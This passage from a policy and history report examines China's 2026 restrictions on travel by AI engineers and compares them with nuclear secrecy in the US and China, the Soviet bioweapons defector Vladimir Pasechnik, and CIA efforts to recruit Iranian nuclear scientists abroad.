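Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law is much broader. The standing committee of the National People's Congress adopted the law in 2012, long before the government saw AI engineers as strategic assets. Its national security clause does not require a violation. Song and Guan's remark about occupation and employer concerns the technology ground in Order 841, and the wording of Article 12 contains no similar limit.

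Article 12 provides for exit bans, not a permit system. An authority could create one in practice by banning an engineer from leaving, informing the border police and lifting the ban for each trip it approves. It could conceivably do the same to a relative by arguing that the relative's departure would help the engineer defect. Since 15 September, however, every such decision should come with written notice unless the exception applies. The accounts of Bloomberg's two reports describe agencies informing people but mention no written decision or legal provision.

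Order 837, on outbound investment, can explain even less. Li signed it on 5 May and it took effect on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). The officials said the government had long managed outbound investment through departmental rules and now needed higher-level legislation to protect investors and safeguard sovereignty and security. TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026), which relays a Radio France Internationale report, links the new rules to efforts to keep high-tech talent in the country.

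The connection is real in a case like that of Manus, whose founders moved the company and its team abroad and then sold it. An official could now oppose such a move under State Council Order 837, and Song and Guan tell companies to check the investment rules before relocating a core team. But the order regulates investments, so it does not cover an engineer flying to a conference. At most, a breach of the order might fall under the "other regulations" in the third ground of Article 4 and so lead to an exit ban.

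This leaves informal pressure, which needs no legal basis. The Next Web called the restrictions informal in May. An official can tell a founder that certain employees should ask permission before they travel, and the founder will probably make sure they do, because founders depend on the government's goodwill. The same pressure can cover families just as easily. It also suits a list based on officials' judgment of each person's importance, because nobody has to prove that the person meets a statutory test.

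Informal pressure is less effective at the border, because officers generally need a formal order to stop someone with a valid passport. No published case shows what happens when a listed engineer who still has a passport tries to leave without the required approval. The engineer might get on the plane and face the consequences later, or might be turned back because an authority had quietly issued a ban.

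The State Secrets Law may well cover some of the people on the lists. For the others, and for nearly all the relatives, officials most likely rely on pressure, knowing that Article 12 would let them stop almost anyone who resisted. This arrangement is convenient for the government because a person who has only received a request has no decision to appeal.

### The cost to recruitment

Bloomberg warned in May that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and in September it wrote of a possible further chilling effect on the industry. Since officials reportedly choose people by their importance, engineers who do outstanding work may become subject to a permit requirement. After September the requirement may also apply to their spouses and children, including for family visits or summer courses. Engineers who expect this may avoid the most sensitive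 projects or leave early.

*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a digest of a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes an analyst named Li at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, on the wider effects of visa rules, export controls and travel scrutiny. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep enough contacts and money to move between countries, while students, mid-career engineers and young entrepreneurs become less mobile. China's approval list, by contrast, restricts the most prominent people first. Together, these restrictions could mean that senior staff need permission to leave and junior staff find fewer countries willing to let them in.

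In Li's words, "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the know-how that people carry in their heads and pass on by working together, such as a sense of which training run is about to fail. The restrictions are meant to keep this knowledge in China. But they also mean that the companies learn less from foreign laboratories, because their engineers pick up such knowledge when they travel.

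The list is predicted to hurt recruitment, but so far no one has published figures on engineers who left early or turned down a job because of it. Some engineers may consider the restriction a fair trade for high pay and interesting work, as nuclear scientists in many countries have done.

### How little outsiders can count

The number of people on the list is not known even to within a factor of ten. Bloomberg's sources spoke of selected individuals in May and of several notified families in September, which could mean a few dozen names or many hundreds. It is also unclear whether there is one central list or whether different agencies keep their own. The reports refer only to unnamed "relevant authorities".

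No one has reported how often the authorities refuse requests to travel. The rule is close to a duty to report trips if they approve nearly every request within a few days, but close to an exit ban if they reject most. Even official figures would not fully show how strict the rule is, because an engineer who expects a refusal may never apply, and a company may drop a trip after an informal telephone call.

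The roles covered are just as uncertain. Bloomberg could not say in May what level of seniority the restrictions would reach or which jobs officials might add. Founders and executives are the easiest to identify because they give speeches and sign contracts. The researchers on the list are harder to identify, and they would interest a foreign intelligence service or a treaty inspector more.

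## Nuclear scientists who vanished from print in the United States and China

Chinese engineers who need permission to travel in 2026 still put their names on their papers, so outsiders can learn that they exist. Some earlier nuclear scientists became less visible. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, and from about 1958 China kept the designers of its atomic bomb out of public view. A Soviet physicist noticed the American silence and correctly concluded that the United States had a bomb project. The American analysts who tried to estimate the date of China's first bomb relied mainly on photographs of buildings and wrote very little about missing scientists.

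### Szilard's failed pact of 1939

Physicists learned at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether fission released enough neutrons. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed his plan from letters and interviews. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that they could later prove who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

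Most of the people Szilard needed agreed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought publication was basic to scientific morality but accepted the majority's wish. Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy would work. Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, refused. He had little sympathy with secrecy and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. As far as he knew, its only backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. A news release had also wrongly suggested that an American laboratory had announced his team's main result first. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, blames the refusal on one letter in an American journal, but Weart's fuller account is more convincing.

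On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Soviet scientists also learned from the open literature. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, called for organised military work on atomic energy and relied on research papers published mostly abroad.

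### How Breit's committee worked

American physicists went on publishing about fission for another year. In February 1940 Szilard held back a paper of his own on reactors, and in April he persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. He couldn't persuade every author in the country individually, and the government would not act. At a meeting on 27 April an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

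Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised that censorship. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and proposed to a committee of its research council that physicists review papers before publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates Breit's plan to around the beginning of June. Breit may have raised the idea in April and begun writing to editors in June. The council set up a committee on publications, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. In *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), he recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

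Under Breit's plan, the subcommittee saw every paper on fission before a journal printed it. Breit mailed the papers to a few physicists for comment and worked closely with Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Harold Urey. They released the papers they judged harmless and withheld the rest from all but a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. That probably mattered to scientists whose careers depended on being first. Szilard had earlier suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up a publication.

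The scheme relied on trust. Nobody had officially cleared the reviewers, and Breit left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him. The editors cooperated voluntarily, largely because of the war. As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who led the nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

Two of Lawrence's colleagues also unintentionally strengthened the case for secrecy. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940, they reported the first step towards making plutonium, an element that can fuel a bomb, without seeing the connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Within a few weeks, Breit's group controlled all American publication on the subject.

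Szilard and his allies had already kept two of the most valuable papers out of print. In one, Louis Turner of Princeton described the route to plutonium without realising that it was the easiest way to a bomb. The other reported Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and abandoned carbon for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

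### How Flerov read the silence

The physicists could hide their results, but any regular reader of the journals could see that they had stopped publishing. They made little effort to conceal this. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular account, he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union resume nuclear research and start building a bomb.

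Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. He could expect foreign physicists to check or dispute such a discovery, but the paper drew no response. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, believes the American authorities ignored it to avoid revealing their interest. Weart describes the review of American manuscripts but mentions no instruction to ignore foreign ones.

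Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing, although the subject had produced a rush of discoveries in 1939 and its most important questions were still open. A general decline in physics publishing would have been much weaker evidence of bomb work, because physicists were leaving their laboratories for many kinds of war work. Breit himself went on to work on proximity fuses, which set off a shell when it comes near its target, so anyone who took his absence from print later in the war as a sign of bomb work would have been mistaken.

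Flerov's famous letter to Stalin probably did not start the Soviet project. Soviet agents in London had obtained secret papers from Britain's study of the bomb by the autumn of 1941, months before he wrote it. In September 1942, the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume. Even Scientific Russia, which celebrates Flerov, links his recall from the front in 1943 to confirmation from intelligence. An expert could work out from journals that a project existed, but could not learn its methods or progress, which Stalin's spies were already reporting.

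### The designers China hid

Mao Zedong approved a full-scale nuclear program in January 1955, and three years later the government set up a weapons research institute in Beijing. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that the government did not announce the institute or its other nuclear sites. Even insiders generally used code names or uninformative titles, such as Plant 404. In 1962 a design academy in Qinghai, a remote western province, replaced the Beijing institute.

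Deng Jiaxian earned a doctorate at Purdue University in Indiana in 1950 and then returned to China. He joined the country's nuclear weapons program in 1958, when he was 34. According to official Chinese biographies, he told his wife that he was changing jobs but could not tell her where he was going or what he would do. He could not publish his weapons work, and the government kept his role secret until a few weeks before his death in 1986.

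Wang Ganchang was much better known abroad. In the late 1950s he worked at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, where his group discovered a new subatomic particle. He joined the weapons program in 1961 under the name Wang Jing and used it for 17 years. During that time he gave up open research in particle physics and contact with his foreign colleagues.

Yu Min, a theorist who had never studied abroad, left basic research on the atomic nucleus around 1961 to work on the hydrogen bomb. The state did not declassify his name until 1988, and his wife reportedly had not known what his job was.

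Chinese biographers present all three men as models of sacrifice and may exaggerate their isolation. The weapons institute was in Beijing until 1962, so Deng's secret job did not at first take him away from the city where his family lived. Long separations are more plausible after the institute moved to Qinghai.

The concealment was also incomplete. Chen Ning Yang, a Nobel-winning physicist in the United States and a friend of Deng's since their youth, later wrote that after the 1964 test, American newspapers had repeatedly named Deng as a leader of the bomb program. When Yang visited China in 1971, he met Deng in Beijing.

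Taiwan Review's *Mao's Nuclear Base And Prospects* (1966) includes Wang, under his real name, in a list of 11 nuclear scientists assigned to Lanzhou, a city in north-western China. The magazine gave no source for the list, and it seems to have put Wang in the wrong place, since the design academy was in Qinghai. The list omits Deng and Yu. The compiler may have listed physicists who were well known before the program began. Such a list would include Wang, who was in his fifties when he took his false name, and miss younger men.

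### What Washington knew before the test

China exploded its first nuclear device at Lop Nur, in its western desert, on 16 October 1964. US analysts had been trying to predict the date for years.

*The Chinese Communist AE Program*, a CIA digest from May 1960, said that China might have a nuclear weapons program but that evidence for one was lacking. Deng had been working on the bomb for nearly two years by then. The CIA knew that the Soviet Union was training Chinese nuclear scientists and that China took part in research at Dubna, but the only person the digest named was the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had given a speech at the opening of a reactor.

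By December 1960 the agency considered 1963 the most probable year for a first test. Its analysts also assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, which reactors produce, rather than uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment is laborious, a first bomb needs less plutonium than uranium, and the earlier nuclear powers had all begun with plutonium.

Most of the new evidence over the next few years came from the air. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes the importance of satellites and of U-2 spy planes flown by pilots from Taiwan. In *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), US analysts credited their new information mainly to photography. They believed they had found a small plutonium reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, and calculated the date of the test from it.

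They thought the reactor could not have started before early 1962. They allowed a year for irradiating the fuel and another nine to twelve months for cooling it, extracting the plutonium and making a device. They therefore put the earliest possible test in early 1964, but expected it in late 1964 or 1965 if there were ordinary difficulties. They had also photographed an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but did not expect it to produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and thought 1968 or 1969 more likely.

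The forecast of a test in late 1964 or 1965 included the correct date, but the analysts began to favor a later date just before the test. Photographs from 6 to 9 August 1964 showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nur, with bunkers and instrument sites being built around it. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, judged that the site could be ready in about two months. But the analysts now thought the Baotou reactor had started no earlier than late 1963, which ruled out a plutonium test before mid-1965 unless China had another source. They admitted that it would be odd to prepare a site so long before a bomb was ready. On balance they still expected the test after the end of 1964, but it took place 51 days after the date of their estimate.

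The device contained uranium-235, "to our surprise", as Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary. The uranium had come from Lanzhou. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, found that State Department analysts were still puzzled about its origin weeks later. They knew about the Lanzhou plant but did not believe it had been running long enough. The analysts may have been wrong about Baotou too. Burr and Richelson describe a plant for nuclear fuel components there and place the plutonium production reactor at Jiuquan, though Burr's later account still mentions a small reactor at Baotou.

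The explosion itself did not surprise Washington. Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced on 29 September that a test might come soon, and a China specialist in his department was confident that it would. Zhan (2007), in *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that American intelligence got the outline of the program right despite its clear mistake about the material.

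The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, came closer to the date of China's test. When an American diplomat asked him in September, he said without hesitation that China could test at almost any time. Soviet experts had met Chinese weapons scientists in person. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Soviet delegation went to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how to make a nuclear weapon. Those contacts may have helped Moscow judge China's progress, but Burr's summary of Dobrynin's conversation does not include the basis for his answer.

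### Whether hiding the scientists misled Washington

Declassified estimates show that American analysts predicted the timing of China's bomb test from China's buildings and fissile material. Their main mistake was to assume that China would use plutonium. The estimates do not support the conclusion that the analysts misjudged the bomb because China had hidden the people building it.

*Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) estimated that China had only about 2,000 well-trained and experienced scientists in all fields, some 600 of them with doctoral-level training from the West. About 1,000 more had returned from the Soviet Union with doctorates but little research experience. Including technicians, China had perhaps 40,000 people in research, compared with 300,000 in Japan. Analysts could count a man like Deng among the 600 because of his American degree without knowing where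 he had gone.

Qian Xuesen, whom they called Chien Hsueh-sen, was the only weapons scientist they discussed by name. He had played a leading part in American missile work before 1950 and now ran the Institute of Mechanics in Beijing. The analysts knew his post and some of his problems. They thought administrative duties, ideological training, poor laboratories and a lack of competent junior staff had prevented significant missile research. Knowing who the leading expert was and where he worked was not enough to forecast the pace of the work. Their successors in 1963 predicted that China would need three or four years after its first nuclear test to develop a missile warhead, but China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966, two years after the test.

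In the August 1964 estimate, the analysts also wrote that China had relatively few people with the necessary competence and could not be sure of avoiding unexpected difficulties. They reasoned that China might therefore have prepared the test site early so that it would not cause a delay, which would explain why the site was nearly ready when, by their reckoning, the bomb was not. The belief that China had few qualified scientists thus supported the wrong forecast, but it did not depend on Deng or Wang being hidden.

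Secrecy protected the program because hardly anyone who knew about it talked to the Americans. Burr and Richelson found that human sources and intercepted communications had yielded little specific information. Removing scientists' names from print was a small part of this secrecy. A complete list of the bomb's designers would not have told Washington what was inside the device, though someone who worked at Lanzhou could have. The CIA has withheld some passages of the estimates, and these could include reports from human sources, but the released text contains no sign that missing names affected the forecast.

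The 1962 analysts did not believe China could have a hydrogen bomb by the end of the decade, but it exploded one in June 1967. Yu Min was central to the bomb's design, and almost nobody abroad knew of him. The analysts gave no reasons for their judgment, so it is impossible to tell whether knowing about Yu would have changed it.

After China's 1964 nuclear test, American analysts were more careful about drawing conclusions from the size of the country's scientific workforce. In the Scientific Intelligence Committee's *Science and Technology in Communist China Through 1970* (1965), they still found a severe shortage of competent scientists but now thought China could succeed in a few priority fields by concentrating its best people on them. A government can move its most able scientists into weapons work without announcing it, so a small total number of scientists is little reassurance.

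### When a missing name is evidence

A scientist's absence is evidence only to observers who already knew of the scientist and expected them to appear, and it is stronger evidence if they had appeared regularly. Flerov could interpret the silence because he knew who had been publishing on fission and what they were likely to publish next. American analysts were in a similar position with Qian, so his sudden disappearance from his institute would have been informative to them. Yu's move to weapons work in 1961 was unlikely to alarm anyone abroad, because few foreigners would have been expecting his next paper.

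A scientist's disappearance from print could also have an ordinary explanation. Wang left Dubna in 1960, when the Soviet and Chinese governments were falling out, so his former colleagues could attribute his silence to politics. Many Chinese scholars had lost their positions in the campaign against "rightists" that began in 1957. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, most Chinese academic journals stopped appearing, and scientists who had nothing to do with weapons also vanished from print.

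Anyone who hopes to learn from disappearances therefore has to record scientists' names and publishing habits while they are still publishing. To notice when China's bomb designers stopped, a foreign observer would have needed such a record by 1958, when Deng was a little-known physicist of 34.

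## Scientists who spoke abroad: Soviet germ weapons and Iran's nuclear program

Georgy Flerov inferred a bomb project from journals alone, but an intelligence service needs someone inside a project to learn how the work is going, and insiders are easier to reach abroad. In 1989 a Soviet germ-weapons scientist defected to Britain while on a business trip to Paris. In the 2000s the CIA reportedly arranged scientific conferences so that its officers could meet Iranian nuclear scientists. The Soviet Union and Iran both controlled their scientists' travel, but they let some go abroad because they wanted what the scientists could bring back.

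### How the Soviet Union controlled people with secrets

Soviet citizens needed the state's permission to go abroad, and knowledge of state secrets was a standard reason for refusing it. The restriction could last long after the secret work ended. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968. In 1975 the authorities still cited his knowledge of secrets when they refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. Sakharov was by then the country's best-known dissident, so secrecy was probably not their only reason.

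People who were still useful to the state had a better chance of travelling. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories that secretly developed biological weapons, although it had signed the 1972 convention banning them. Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, became Biopreparat's first deputy director. He recalled in *Biohazard* that he had full authority to approve foreign trips, though Yury Kalinin, who ran the agency, wanted to hear about them. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had its own chief inside the agency.

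Many of the staff had little contact with foreigners at home either. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who visited Biopreparat laboratories in 1991, told the American public television programme Frontline that some of the people there had never met anyone from the West (*Dr. Christopher Davis*). By 1988 the agency had written a manual of questions foreign inspectors might ask, with answers for employees to memorise.

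### Pasechnik's trip to Paris

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, one of Biopreparat's most important research laboratories. About six months before his trip, he told Alibek that a French maker of pharmaceutical equipment had invited him to see its new fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. Alibek agreed immediately, because he thought the machines might be useful and that Pasechnik had earned a visit to Paris.

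Pasechnik flew out in October 1989 with a colleague from the institute. While they were away, his deputy telephoned to say Alibek had called all the directors to a meeting near Moscow. Pasechnik asked his colleague to book him a flight on Friday, a day earlier than planned, and said the colleague could stay on. On Friday morning the colleague found him lying in bed fully dressed, with cigarette butts on the floor, although Pasechnik did not smoke. Pasechnik hugged him and said goodbye with a Russian word normally used for long partings. The colleague flew home on Saturday and found Pasechnik's wife waiting at the airport. Alibek heard this account from the deputy, so some details may have changed in the retelling.

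Pasechnik went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, describes his arrival as unexpected, so British intelligence had apparently not recruited him. Officers checked his identity within hours and flew him to England, where he spent several years in a safe house answering questions. Zilinskas dates the first public use of Pasechnik's name to 1994, but The Spectator (1993) had printed it in January of the previous year.

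The safeguards on the trip failed for ordinary reasons. Alibek had noticed that Pasechnik was unhappy and dreaded compulsory retirement at 55, but he did not report it, and he kept quiet about it after the defection because it would have made him look worse. The travelling companion was a subordinate, so Pasechnik could tell him to take a later flight. Pasechnik also defected while his wife was still in the Soviet Union. Having family at home therefore does not always prevent a traveller from defecting, although China's 2026 rule for executives' relatives seems to be based on the assumption that it does.

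The defection also led officials to decide, a few weeks later, to destroy everything at Pasechnik's institute that related to secret work and to turn the institute into the civilian laboratory its cover story described. Alibek wrote that this left a major hole in the weapons program.

### What he added to Western suspicions

Western governments had suspected a Soviet germ-weapons program for a decade. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to Davis, British analysts were sure by the mid-to-late 1980s that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program, but many academics were sceptical. The analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones", in his words, but had few details of the weapons. They were still debating whether the weapons were for the battlefield or could decide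 a whole war.

Pasechnik answered that question. Davis, who helped debrief him, said the first message he read about the case made clear that much of the program was strategic. The Soviet Union was preparing plague and smallpox for use against large civilian populations. Both diseases pass from person to person, so an attacker would need to infect relatively few people at first. Pasechnik also described work on a plague bacterium that would resist antibiotics. His institute had developed a mill that used a blast of air to turn germs into fine powder, and had studied how to spray them from cruise missiles.

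But his knowledge had limits. The Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* credits him with describing a network of several thousand scientists and technicians. Davis later spoke of tens of thousands of people at about 50 establishments, and of separate military laboratories. Soviet officials told staff only what they needed to know for their own work, and most who worked on the weapons did not know the purpose of the whole program. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that defectors and other witnesses had described only the nominally civilian side. The larger military side was still unknown to outsiders, at least in published work.

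### From the embassy to the laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so a state that suspects a violation can consult the other side or complain to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot demand to see a laboratory. The United States and Britain chose to protest privately. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reconstructs the exchanges from Soviet documents.

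On 14 May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow told Soviet officials that they had information about a large secret program. Alibek dates this protest to late 1989, but Hoffman's date fits better with Davis's recollection that the two governments' leaders approved it in April. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the senior Communist Party official in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the program. On 17 May US Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, as they drove to a monastery outside Moscow. President George H. W. Bush discussed it with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June.

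Baker handed over a second paper in July, and a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the reply. On 1 August Foreign Minister Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." The documents Hoffman obtained show that Shevardnadze knew of the concealment and took part in discussions about it. Alibek believed that Shevardnadze was not one of the few people who knew about the program, but the documents are better evidence than Alibek's impression.

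After long negotiations, a small American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites over two weeks in January 1991: one in Leningrad, presumably Pasechnik's old institute, two south of Moscow, and one at Koltsovo in Siberia. To prepare, Biopreparat had spent the equivalent of $400,000 on a false civilian history for its plants, and Alibek had planned to move the most suspicious equipment into storage. During the visits, officials made long speeches, banned video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves.

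At Obolensk, one of the sites near Moscow, Davis's group found a steel chamber with a heavily dented door. The visitors thought the dents came from tests in which explosives scattered germs, but their hosts said a workman had made them with a hammer. When Davis tried to use a torch inside the unlit chamber, one of the Soviet staff grabbed it and would not let go for several minutes. At Koltsovo, the tour stopped for about an hour after questions about smallpox, and Davis supposed that the staff were phoning their superiors for instructions.

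The team found no weapon, and its hosts could describe almost everything it saw as vaccine or defence research. It left more suspicious, according to Hoffman. Davis had debriefed Pasechnik, so he was not a neutral judge of what the dents meant. But Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account, according to Saxon's *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001). The Russian government also acknowledged the program after Boris Yeltsin became president, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). Together with the Soviet papers, these confirmations put the central claim beyond reasonable doubt.

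Pasechnik had given the visitors' governments strong grounds to ask for access, though he could not show the visitors a weapon. Inspectors who knew nothing about the program might have accepted clean laboratories and confident answers.

### The CIA at scientific conferences

A scientist with no plan to defect can still meet an intelligence officer abroad. Daniel Golden, an editor at ProPublica, interviewed former CIA officers about how they used academic conferences. One officer, whom he calls R, looked for scientists who had spoken at the same event at least twice and would probably return. Trainees compiled a profile of the scientist's education and former teachers. R then invented a company, printed business cards and attended the conference posing as a businessman.

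The first meeting, called a "bump", lasted only long enough for the scientist to remember R's face. R made sure nobody else noticed the meeting, because a government minder who saw them talking would report it. Over the next few days, R ran into the scientist repeatedly, praised the scientist's work, and then offered his company's money for a research project. The price for a Pakistani scientist was $1,000 to $5,000. Once scientists had taken the money, the CIA could pressure them, because they could lose their careers or even their lives if exposed. They could then go home and keep their jobs, with no public sign that anything had changed.

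A traveller can also give away information without talking. In 2011 the FBI warned American academics that a conference host might plug a thumb drive into a speaker's laptop, supposedly to get the presentation, and copy every file on the computer.

An unnamed former officer explained how the CIA staged conferences for Iranian scientists. The agency chose a target in consultation with Israel and paid $500,000 to $2 million for the event through a businessman. The host institute did not know where the money came from. The subject had to match the target's research and have civilian uses, so that Iran had a respectable reason to send someone. Iran sent people, under guard, to follow new research, meet equipment suppliers and present its program as peaceful.

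The officer then had to get the scientist away from the guards. Once, kitchen workers recruited by the CIA poisoned the guards' food. Another time, an officer knocked on the scientist's hotel door after surveillance showed that his guards were asleep. If the scientist agreed to leave, the CIA arranged travel papers with allied services and tried to bring out his wife and children too.

Most of the evidence for these operations comes from former officers who would not give their names and may have exaggerated their successes. Two academics supported part of one story, about an Iranian centrifuge engineer who earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A professor there remembered a young man in his laboratory who had worked on centrifuges in Iran. But Golden writes that the CIA had smuggled this engineer out of Iran, so the best-supported case may not have involved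 a conference. In a talk reported by Princeton Alumni Weekly, Golden made the narrower claim that the CIA had set up at least one such conference.

The number of defectors is also uncertain. The New Republic's *What Did The Iranian Defectors Say?* cites a 2007 Los Angeles Times report that the CIA had begun the program, called Brain Drain, in 2005 and that it had produced a "handful" of significant departures. A 2026 New Yorker account by Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, suggests far more success. According to the long extracts in Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, Chalker usually had about ten minutes to offer a scientist and his family a comfortable life in America, and to explain that if he refused, someone would kill him. By his account, three-quarters of the scientists he approached eventually agreed to cooperate.

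A more senior official confirmed the outline of Chalker's account to the magazine, and SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* says its reporter found other sources who considered Chalker good at the job. The reporter found no evidence that the United States itself had killed anyone. The two accounts may be compatible, because some of the scientists may have cooperated without leaving Iran and others may have left after 2007. Still, a success rate of three-quarters is hard to interpret without knowing how many people Chalker approached.

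Foreign travel mattered more in Iran's case because the United States has had no embassy there since the hostage crisis of 1979. *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA*, a Reuters investigation republished by Asharq Al-Awsat, explains that the CIA must recruit Iranians abroad or online. The online method was dangerous for informants. Until 2013 the agency ran a secret messaging system hidden in crude news and hobby websites. Iran began hunting for informants in 2009, and CIA blunders helped it succeed. Iranian state media claimed that it caught dozens. A travel ban would not have ended recruitment, but it would have pushed the CIA towards a method more likely to get its sources arrested.

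Intelligence services can also draw false conclusions from conference attendance. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, wrote that American spies kept seeing Iraqi specialists in chemistry and biology at international symposiums. Those sightings helped persuade the George W. Bush administration, wrongly, that Saddam Hussein was still developing weapons of mass destruction. Golden suggests that some of the spies lacked the scientific training to understand what they saw.

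### The case of Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in June 2009 while on a pilgrimage to Mecca. He reappeared in the United States a year later and flew back to Tehran in July 2010. Iran arrested him and sentenced him to death for spying. Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist* (2016) gives 3 August 2016 as the reported date of his execution, and the judiciary confirmed the execution four days later. Neither Iran nor the United States disputes this outline.

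After his return, Amiri said that the CIA had abducted him, while American officials said he had defected willingly, according to JURIST's *Iran executes nuclear scientist for defecting to US* (2016). The kidnapping story at first suited Iran, but Iranian courts later treated him as a spy. A judiciary spokesman said he had given "vital information about the country to the enemy", according to Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016). Amiri's mother said that he had not had a fair trial.

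Amiri's own statements do not settle the matter, because he appeared in contradictory videos while he was in America. In one, he said he was free and studying for a degree, but Snopes (2016) cites reporting by the journalist David Sanger that the CIA had produced that video. According to Sanger, Amiri was meanwhile telling his American handlers that he had made a mistake and wanted to go home to see his son. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) reported that nobody had determined whether he returned to Iran willingly or because of threats to his family.

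He most likely defected and then regretted it. A government that had kidnapped a scientist would have had good reason not to let him fly home and describe it. But the evidence that he defected comes mainly from American officials, who would hardly have admitted to an abduction.

Whether Amiri defected or the CIA seized him, the practical conclusion for Iran's security services was that it happened because he was abroad. He was on a religious journey, so a rule covering only conferences and business trips would not have applied to him. Having a son in Iran did not keep him from disappearing, but it may have brought him back. His fate might frighten some scientists out of talking to the CIA, but anyone who had already defected would have learned from it not to return.

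### The killings of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, at the start of a twelve-day war, and killed some of its leading nuclear scientists. The next day Israel said it had killed nine, according to Michigan Public's *Israel says it killed 9 Iranian nuclear scientists, and braces for attacks* (2025). In August, *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025) put the number at more than 30. A research institute's assessment, described in Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*, counted 19 scientists whose deaths both Israel and Iran had confirmed. Nineteen is the safest figure, and the higher one may include people whom only one side has identified or whose work was less central.

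Israel could find these scientists inside Iran. It had scores of trained agents there before the war, according to *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026). ProPublica reported that Israeli operatives had identified the scientists' bedrooms.

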